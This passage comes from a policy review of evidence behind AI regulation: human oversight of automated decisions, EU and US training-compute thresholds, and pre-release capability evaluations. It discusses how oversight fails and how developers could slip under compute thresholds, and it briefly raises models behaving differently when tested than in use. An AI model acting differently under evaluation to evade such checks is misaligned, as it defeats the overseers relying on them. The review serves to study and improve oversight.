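| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | An agency can escape the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decision-making | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual remedies do little |

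The counts apply to Green's collection rather than to oversight policies in general, because he didn't draw a random sample and a quarter of the documents concern tools he picked for being controversial. The first objection has also weakened a little in Europe, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

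Green cites two kinds of failure as evidence that people can't do what these policies require. The first is automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. The second is overriding the system when it is right. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

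The obvious remedies have a poor record too. Studies that Green cites found that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. In one encouraging case he reports, staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors, so oversight does not always fail. But Green shows that lawmakers had little reason to assume it would succeed.

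### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it wouldn't trust to decide alone, reassure the public that a person has the final say, and blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system all blamed the investigation, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

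His other main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees this as contradictory because a score can't improve sentences without changing some of them.

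This second argument is itself an empirical assumption, with less evidence behind it than the first. In *Loomis*, a court accepted a tool partly because judges could overrule it, but that doesn't show that agencies with an oversight rule adopt more bad algorithms than agencies without one. To test this, someone would have to compare adoption in similar jurisdictions before and after such a rule, which Green did not do.

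Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to publish a written justification, including evidence that the planned oversight works. Developers would test the system with laypeople in a laboratory, then with the professionals who will use it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm. None of the policies Green reviewed required pre-deployment tests of how people and algorithms work together.

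The proposal would produce the missing evidence, but it depends on the assumptions that laboratory behaviour resembles behaviour at work and that public review stops harmful systems. Green's model for the second stage is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires the city council to approve surveillance technology. He describes the procedure but not how well it has worked.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

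The European Commission's own research service has since run a large test of whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The team published the results in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), and a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

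First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. To measure how well they would do a job, the team counted how many sets of four numbers each person could add up in five minutes. To measure how well they would repay a loan, it told them a loan of 100 units would grow to 300 and let them choose how much to return. The team then trained two kinds of AI model to predict the results from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

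In summer 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The team assigned 460 to work without AI, 474 to get advice from the fair AI and 477 to get it from the generic AI. It told the generic AI group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more of the loan.

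They largely ignored the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The team had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more than the generic one, but they followed both equally. Ignoring the advice was also expensive:

| Average result of the chosen applicant | Banking (units repaid) | Hiring (correct sums) |
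|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Generic AI, people's actual choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI, if they had followed it | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI, people's actual choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI, if they had followed it | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The people chose applicants about as well as random selection would have. The table probably overstates how well the AI did, though, because the team did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

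The effects on discrimination were small. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, who had about a 54% chance of being chosen over otherwise identical men. The fair AI removed this gap. The generic AI pushed choices towards men and Germans, but the team's accounts of the gender effect differ. In the conference paper, the team reports that the bias against men became a bias against women, while in the results chapter of the longer report it reports only that the bias against men shrank. In both publications, the team found that the generic AI made people less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not stop German professionals from disfavouring Italians, so a bias audit that tests only the software would miss part of the discrimination.

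Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by a biased AI. This is true in that a biased adviser made human decisions more discriminatory on nationality. But an oversight rule is meant to improve on what the AI would do alone, and the team did not report how discriminatory the AI's own picks would have been. Those picks would almost certainly have favoured men far more than the final choices did, because gender carried high importance in the AI's grades. By that comparison, the overseers removed most of the AI's gender bias, though by ignoring the AI rather than detecting the bias. Afterwards, people with the generic AI rated it as no less fair than the others rated theirs.

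The setting also differs from a real office. One of the main arguments for involving a person is that they can add knowledge the AI lacks, but the professionals saw only the information that the AI had. They made quick choices for a few euros, and nobody had made them responsible for preventing discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Such guidance might improve the results, but the experiment did not test that.

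### Human–AI combinations in 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

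To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' $g$, which is a difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average of the combination} - \text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The full formula also corrects slightly for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

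Vaccaro and colleagues found that humans and AI working together did worse overall than whichever did better alone (95% confidence interval for $g$ −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people working alone ($g$ = 0.64). Both results can be true because the AI was often better than the people, and people with AI advice ended up somewhere in between.

The average combines two situations with very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g$ = −0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns using the same design on two tasks. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when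 to trust themselves. Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference on average.

### Why lower accuracy can still mean less harm

The figure of −0.23 does not settle whether oversight rules work, because it compares the combination with the better of two alternatives, while a rule's effect depends on what the company would do without it. If the company would otherwise let the AI decide, the split results are more relevant, and they suggest that oversight improves accuracy where people are good at the task and reduces it where they aren't. If the company would otherwise use no AI, the relevant figure is 0.64.

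Accuracy also treats all errors as equal. Suppose an AI gets a share $e$ of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share $c$ of those errors but also overturns a share $f$ of the correct outputs. If $H_c$ is the average harm from an error that the reviewer corrects and $H_f$ the average harm from one that the reviewer introduces, then oversight reduces harm when

$$e\,c\,H_c > (1-e)\,f\,H_f$$

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a human reviewer corrects 40% of its errors and overturns 3% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 200 errors and adds 285. This lowers accuracy but still reduces total harm if the fixed errors are, on average, more than about 1.4 times as serious as the added ones. That seems plausible if, for example, the reviewer catches absurd outputs but makes mistakes in close cases.

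The condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases and the reviewer behaves as before, they fix 40 errors and add 297, so the fixed errors must be more than seven times as serious as the added ones. AI systems have improved greatly since the experiments in the meta-analysis ended in 2023. Reviewers therefore probably lower accuracy on more tasks now, unless they have learned to intervene less often.

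### Feedback and learning

One reply to the meta-analysis is that its experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, first released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026. A typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

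With feedback, humans and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone ($g$ = 0.12), while without feedback they did worse (−0.17). The evidence for this difference is weak, but it is stronger for studies in which the AI explained its output, where the estimate was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

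This is a correlation between studies, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. Only 24 of the 370 results combine explanations with feedback, and the range of plausible values for that group (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. The reanalysis therefore justifies running new experiments, but it is weak evidence that trained overseers will succeed.

Feedback is also scarce in the jobs that Article 14 covers. A bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Employers have the same problem with the people they don't hire. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that learning suffers when feedback is noisy or late.

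All this research is only indirect evidence about the newest systems. The Joint Research Centre's models rated applicants on at most six characteristics, and most tasks in the meta-analysis asked people to choose between a few fixed options. Someone who oversees an AI agent may have to follow hundreds of actions and notice the one that matters, which is a different skill from accepting or rejecting a score.

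### What the European Data Protection Supervisor concluded

European officials know about these problems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. It lists about a dozen common assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed, including that automation does not influence human judgement and that people and machines work better together. It concludes that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, and that oversight should be one safeguard among several and should not be an excuse to deploy a defective system.

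Drawing on earlier academic work, the EDPS says that effective overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's job centres did not meet all of these conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes.

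Cases like this make it credible that all four conditions are necessary, but they don't show that the four together are enough. Evidence that they are enough would be a workplace that met all four and whose overseers caught most of the errors, but nearly all the EDPS paper's examples are failures. Some of the experiments also suggest that good conditions won't fully solve the problem. In one that the paper cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were.

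### Reasons for oversight that do not depend on accuracy

Someone could accept all this evidence and still want a human to decide, one reason being dignity. Many people hold, as a value judgement, that a person facing prison or the loss of a benefit is owed the attention of someone who can understand their circumstances, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Green criticises oversight rules but also accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context.

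Another reason to require a human is that a named official who makes the decision can be held responsible for it. A third is that an applicant can contest the decision by giving a person new facts and asking for a different answer, a right that GDPR Article 22 partly protects.

These reasons still depend on a few facts. A reviewer who approves a file every ten seconds gives nobody individual attention. Naming a responsible person is little use if, as in Detroit, it lets the people who chose the system avoid blame. A right to contest helps only those who know about it and have the time to use it, and Green doubts that many do. But these facts are much easier to check than whether overseers catch errors. An agency could publish how long reviewers spend on each case, how many people ask for a review and how many of them win. If a government wants oversight mainly for reasons like these, it should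 say so and find another way to control errors.

### A test with planted errors

The best way to find out whether overseers catch errors is to plant some in their normal work. Airports already do this with baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. A bank or employer could do the same by occasionally replacing the AI's recommendation with one known to be wrong. A second team would correct every planted error before it affected an applicant.

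Planted errors give the catch rate, $c$. To estimate $f$, the rate at which reviewers overturn correct outputs, a panel of experts would decide a random sample of ordinary cases without seeing the AI's or the reviewer's answers. The company can record the AI's recommendation before the reviewer sees it, so the AI never has to decide a case alone. The panel would also rate how serious each error was, which gives the two harm terms in the inequality above.

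Testing whether reviewers catch bias needs a slightly different method, because a single biased decision may look reasonable. The researchers could create pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality, have the AI mark down one application in each pair, and send the two to different reviewers. If reviewers correct the bias, the marked-down applications should succeed as often as the others.

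Measuring a catch rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 385 planted errors, or somewhat more if reviewers differ a lot from each other. The planted errors should be rare, since reviewers who expect frequent errors will look harder than they normally would. With one planted error in every 50 cases, the test would need roughly 19,000 cases, which a large lender could supply. It should cover several companies and types of decision, because the results of the meta-analysis varied so much between tasks.

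The same test could settle the dispute about learning. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would find out right after each planted error whether they had caught it, which is the quick feedback that lending and hiring normally lack. The test would then show whether feedback makes people better overseers or whether the better results in the reanalysis had another cause. Regulators could run a first version before December 2027 in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under official supervision.

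## Using training compute to decide which models to regulate

Several laws on general-purpose AI place extra duties on developers of models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is above a set threshold. This relies on the empirical assumption that training compute predicts how dangerous a model is well enough to choose whom to regulate.

Using training compute to decide which models to regulate assumes that models trained with more compute are more capable, and that more capable models do more harm. Researchers have plenty of data on the first claim but very little on the second.

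### The thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then meet extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting.

Because the threshold creates only a presumption, a provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must prove this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, but the consolidated text of July 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives $10^{25}$.

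| Law | Line | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Creates a presumption that the provider can contest | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | $10^{26}$ operations | Triggered duties to notify the government and share test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | Makes the model a "frontier model" by definition | In force |

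A model that took $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train would therefore fall under the EU's presumption but not under California's definition. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the models of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada were below California's threshold in July 2026, based on outside estimates of their training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how courts and regulators might also use compute as a proxy for risk under existing laws that don't mention it.

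### How to estimate training compute

For a standard large language model, the usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, which some newer designs don't.

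Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

This is below the EU line. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is almost four times above it:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula. They also let providers estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. For example, 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips at 40% utilisation would take about 13 weeks to reach $10^{25}$. Estimates may be off by 30%, so a provider that reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ in good faith may be slightly over the threshold.

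Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments doesn't count.

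A more important exclusion applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model above generates 1 trillion tokens of private training data for an 8-billion-parameter model, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in all. Generating the data takes about $8.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations and training the small model takes $7.2 \times 10^{23}$. The total is about 15% of the EU threshold, even though the larger model's training compute was far above it.

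### Heim and Koessler's defence

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for an initial screening of models. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute before they start, when there is no model to test. Cloud companies can check the figure from usage records without seeing the developer's code or data. The measure is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Regulating by compute also spares small organisations, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a $10^{25}$ FLOP training run costs about \$7 million, and for a $10^{26}$ FLOP run about \$70 million.

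They call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk only through a series of imperfect correlations. Compute correlates with loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They would therefore use compute only as an initial filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which safety measures a model needs.

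Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even if a platform has not been shown to be harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also supports a limited role for compute, and argues that it should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

A crude filter is acceptable if its mistakes do little harm. If it wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model may do more harm, because regulators won't examine it closely unless they notice it some other way.

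### Hooker's attack

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues mainly that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let small models do what only large ones could do before, and a model's training total doesn't include the extra computation it uses when answering a question. She also found that no government had justified choosing $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ over another number.

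In her examples, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters, and Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B. But these examples compare parameters, while the laws count operations. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is more than training a model with 176 billion parameters on 0.4 trillion tokens. The Falcon example also holds for compute, since Falcon 180B performed worse than Llama-3 8B despite using about five times as much, based on the developers' published token counts.

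Falcon was also the older model, which suggests that compute is a better guide among models of the same age than across years. A fixed legal threshold, however, has to work for models released in different years.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to each year's models, and an index that combines several measures instead of relying on compute alone. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks how little a filter has to do. Both sides agree that compute is an imperfect measure whose meaning changes over time, but they disagree about how fast it changes and whether a better measure is available early enough. There is now more evidence about this change than either side had in 2024.

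### More models above a fixed line

Epoch AI's data, which Heim and Koessler use, show that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will have passed $10^{26}$. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

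This is a particular problem for the EU because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model trained with just over $10^{25}$ operations and the methods of 2023 may have met that definition that year, but it is unlikely to meet it three years later. The presumption that models above the threshold have high-impact capabilities therefore becomes false for more models each year, and their providers have to prove that it is false.

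In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ and reviewing it twice a year, with the aim of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their study, written for the EU's Joint Research Centre, shares its title and one author (Heim) with the 2024 paper. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local companies.

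Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but the threshold would then depend on how a model compares with the frontier rather than on what it can do. Suppose that each year the largest run grows fourfold and better methods halve the compute needed for any given capability. After two years the threshold has risen from $10^{25}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{26}$, and a developer can match today's $10^{25}$ model with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$, which is 64 times below the new threshold.

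If those abilities are dangerous, they will still be dangerous two years later unless society has found defences by then. A moving threshold suits a regulator who wants early warning of new capabilities, but not one who wants to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon.

### Capability gains outside training

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three sources of improvement that leave the underlying model unchanged: more computation when the model is in use, tools and software built around it, and restricted assets such as classified data. The team works at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler wrote their defence.

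The most direct challenge to training thresholds comes from inference, the computation done when a model is used. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or generate many answers and combine them. Goemans and colleagues cite one such method that brought Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. By the formula above, a model that small would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold, so it was almost certainly far below it. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens at inference.

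These results show that inference can make up for some training, at least on benchmarks, but they don't show that it can make up for an unlimited amount. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference threatens the whole threshold approach but accepts that the gains can level off. A model at the level of GPT-4 might gain little from 100,000 times more inference until researchers found better ways to use it. The paper also explains that counting inference toward the legal threshold would be difficult because the same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another, depending on how much inference each one uses.

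Tools can matter as much. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first system of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code. But both systems used strong commercial models, to which a compute threshold already directs regulators' attention. They are better evidence that developers can't foresee everything users will do with a model than that the threshold picks out the wrong models.

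Changes to a model after its main training run also make training compute a less reliable measure. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They still recommended counting only the main run, because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute. Goemans and colleagues report that post-training has become increasingly resource-intensive since late 2024, which makes that advice outdated and supports the Commission's decision to count all post-training compute.

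Companies can avoid a compute threshold even when all their training compute counts toward it. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos examine several ways to do this, including fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, and using a lot of compute for inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so a company that starts from someone else's model may use very little compute that counts toward the threshold.

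Whether all this undermines a threshold depends on which models gain most. If better tools improve every model by the same amount, the threshold marks a higher level of ability than before but still separates stronger models from weaker ones. That ranking breaks down when small models gain more than large ones, as they do from distillation. Complex tools may have the opposite effect; Goemans and colleagues think they help strong models most. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect on the ranking.

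Training compute needs only to correlate well with capability to work as a filter. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore goes too far in one respect, although it is probably right that the proposition "training compute determines capability" is now false at the frontier. Its example, in which heavy inference lets a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations reach a capability that would otherwise take $10^{26}$, is a possibility rather than a measured result. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen and add controls on how people use models.

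Ansari rated 20 of those controls, such as identity checks on cloud customers, and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial use, but none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual queries also raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run doesn't. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, since a second rater checked only seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

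### Compute predicts capability better than it predicts harm

Researchers have directly tested the claim that training compute predicts capability. Scaling laws, equations fitted to the results of many training runs, relate compute to loss with good accuracy. Loss is a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly and performance on a few tasks has worsened with scale before recovering. Erben and colleagues, who favour thresholds, conclude that the correlation between capabilities and compute in the main training run has weakened. The size of the change is hard to estimate because most leading companies no longer publish their compute. Erben and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with employees. Of the companies with reasoning models that they considered, only DeepSeek had shared details.

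They also propose checking companies' figures by looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is a sensible way to catch cheating, but an honest developer with a very efficient method would look the same as one that underreported its compute. If regulators treated every such model as a reporting error, they would remove the best evidence against the threshold from their data.

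The claim that capability predicts harm has much less support. Erben and colleagues say the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well hospitals, banks and governments cope. Better models may be safer in some ways, because they make fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler say there are no data on whether that effect outweighs the added danger.

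Some harms, such as copyright and privacy problems, can arise with a model of any size. Hooker cites evidence that toxic text and leaks of training data increase with scale even among models far below either legal threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on training compute.

A simple calculation shows how much the chain loses along the way. Suppose compute affects risk only through loss and then capability, and the relationships are linear. The correlations then multiply. If they were 0.9 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.4 between capability and risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be

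$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \approx 0.29$$

Compute would then explain only about 8% of the variation in risk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why more research on scaling laws would help little. Even if compute predicted capability perfectly, its correlation with risk would be only 0.4.

### Counting missed and wrongly caught models

A compute threshold sorts models into those that are regulated and those that aren't, and researchers can count its mistakes if they have a separate measure of which models are dangerous. That measure could be a fixed set of hacking and biology tasks, with a pass mark set in advance and testers who don't know how much compute was used to train each model. The count would be only as good as the tasks, and the validity of such tests is also disputed.

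Suppose researchers test 200 models and 30 of them pass the mark for dangerous capability. The results for the two legal lines might look like this invented example:

| Line | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Other models wrongly caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 24 | 6 | 26 |
| $10^{26}$ | 17 | 13 | 3 |

Raising the threshold would exempt 23 harmless models but miss an additional seven dangerous ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model does less than about 3.3 times as much harm as regulating a harmless one ($23/7$). Governments that argue about the threshold are implicitly disagreeing about this ratio, and none of the laws specifies it.

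The sample has to include models below the threshold. Developers and safety institutes mostly test the largest models, so a small dangerous one can go unnoticed, which makes the threshold look better than it is. Researchers should test every model above $10^{25}$ FLOP and a random sample of those below. They should also add distilled models and models built for heavy inference, and report those results separately. Every model should have the same tools and be tested at two spending limits, say \$10 and \$1,000 per task. If many models below the threshold pass only at the higher limit, critics are right that training compute misses capabilities gained through inference.

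Repeating the count each year with the same tasks would show whether the threshold still works. It is becoming too high if a growing share of dangerous models fall below it, and too low if a growing share of harmless models end up above it. If both happen, compute has become a worse predictor of danger, and changing the threshold won't fix that. Regulators would then need another measure, and the same data could show whether benchmark scores or numbers of users predict danger better. Compute would still have the advantage that a developer knows it before training starts.

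The EU's AI Office is in the best position to do this. Providers of models above the threshold have had to report their compute since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and run its own evaluations. The main statistical limit is the number of dangerous models. If 27 of 30 dangerous models were above the threshold, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%, and successive versions of one model provide less evidence than separate models. A single year's results would probably not justify changing the threshold.

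All this would test only whether compute predicts capability. To test whether it predicts harm, researchers would have to compare incidents involving models above and below the compute threshold. The AI Act requires model providers to report serious incidents only for systemic-risk models, so those reports can't support the comparison. Someone would have to collect incidents for smaller models too, and adjust for how much people use each model, because a popular model will be involved in more incidents even if it is no more dangerous than the rest.

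## Testing models for dangerous abilities before release

A compute threshold mostly decides which developers have to test their models, so its protection depends on what the tests can show. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. Leading AI companies make similar promises in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The main tool is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, such as a set of hacking problems.

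These rules and policies rely on the empirical assumption that tests before release show what a model can do and how it will behave in use. Researchers have useful evidence about parts of this assumption, mostly from tests of harmless abilities, but very little about whether a test result predicts harm.

### The proposals of 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed two kinds of evaluation. Capability evaluations would test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations would test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. The paper listed nine dangerous abilities, including hacking, deception, persuasion and long-term planning. Developers would run the evaluations throughout development and use the results to decide whether to continue training the model, whether to release it and how tightly to secure it.

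Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made such tests part of a plan for regulation. The results would inform a risk assessment, which would determine whether the developer released the model and with what restrictions, if any. Staff at leading AI companies helped write both papers, and the idea spread quickly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists evaluations for dangerous capabilities among the things regulators could require, and nearly all the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed supported such evaluations.

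Neither of the 2023 papers treats a good test result as proof of safety. Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation necessary "but *not sufficient*", and warn that too much faith in the results could lead companies to release risky models. Both papers want developers to keep monitoring a model after release. But a rule that lets a company release a model because it scored below some limit goes further than this. It depends on four narrower assumptions:

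- The test measures the ability it names.
- Testers draw out the model's full ability.
- The results carry over to real use.
- The model behaves the same way when tested as when used.

### Whether a test measures the ability it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. It matters for dangerous abilities because testers often can't have a model do the dangerous thing itself. For example, one test of whether models can manipulate people is a game called Make-me-say, in which the model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. Winning shows some skill at steering a conversation, but it doesn't show whether the model could also talk someone out of their savings.

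*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the designers of such tests deal with this problem. The team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing language models.

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
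| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even when designers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common in alignment benchmarks, which measure qualities such as "harmlessness". The choice of tasks can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

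A benchmark may be valid even if its designers gave no evidence of validity, so these figures don't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which probably include many of those that inform release decisions. The reviewers' judgements were not very consistent either. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement after correcting for chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review is therefore indirect evidence that the validity of tests for dangerous abilities is often in doubt.

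More recent checks are smaller but no more reassuring. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's latest reviews verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and were inconclusive on four others because too little information about them had been published.

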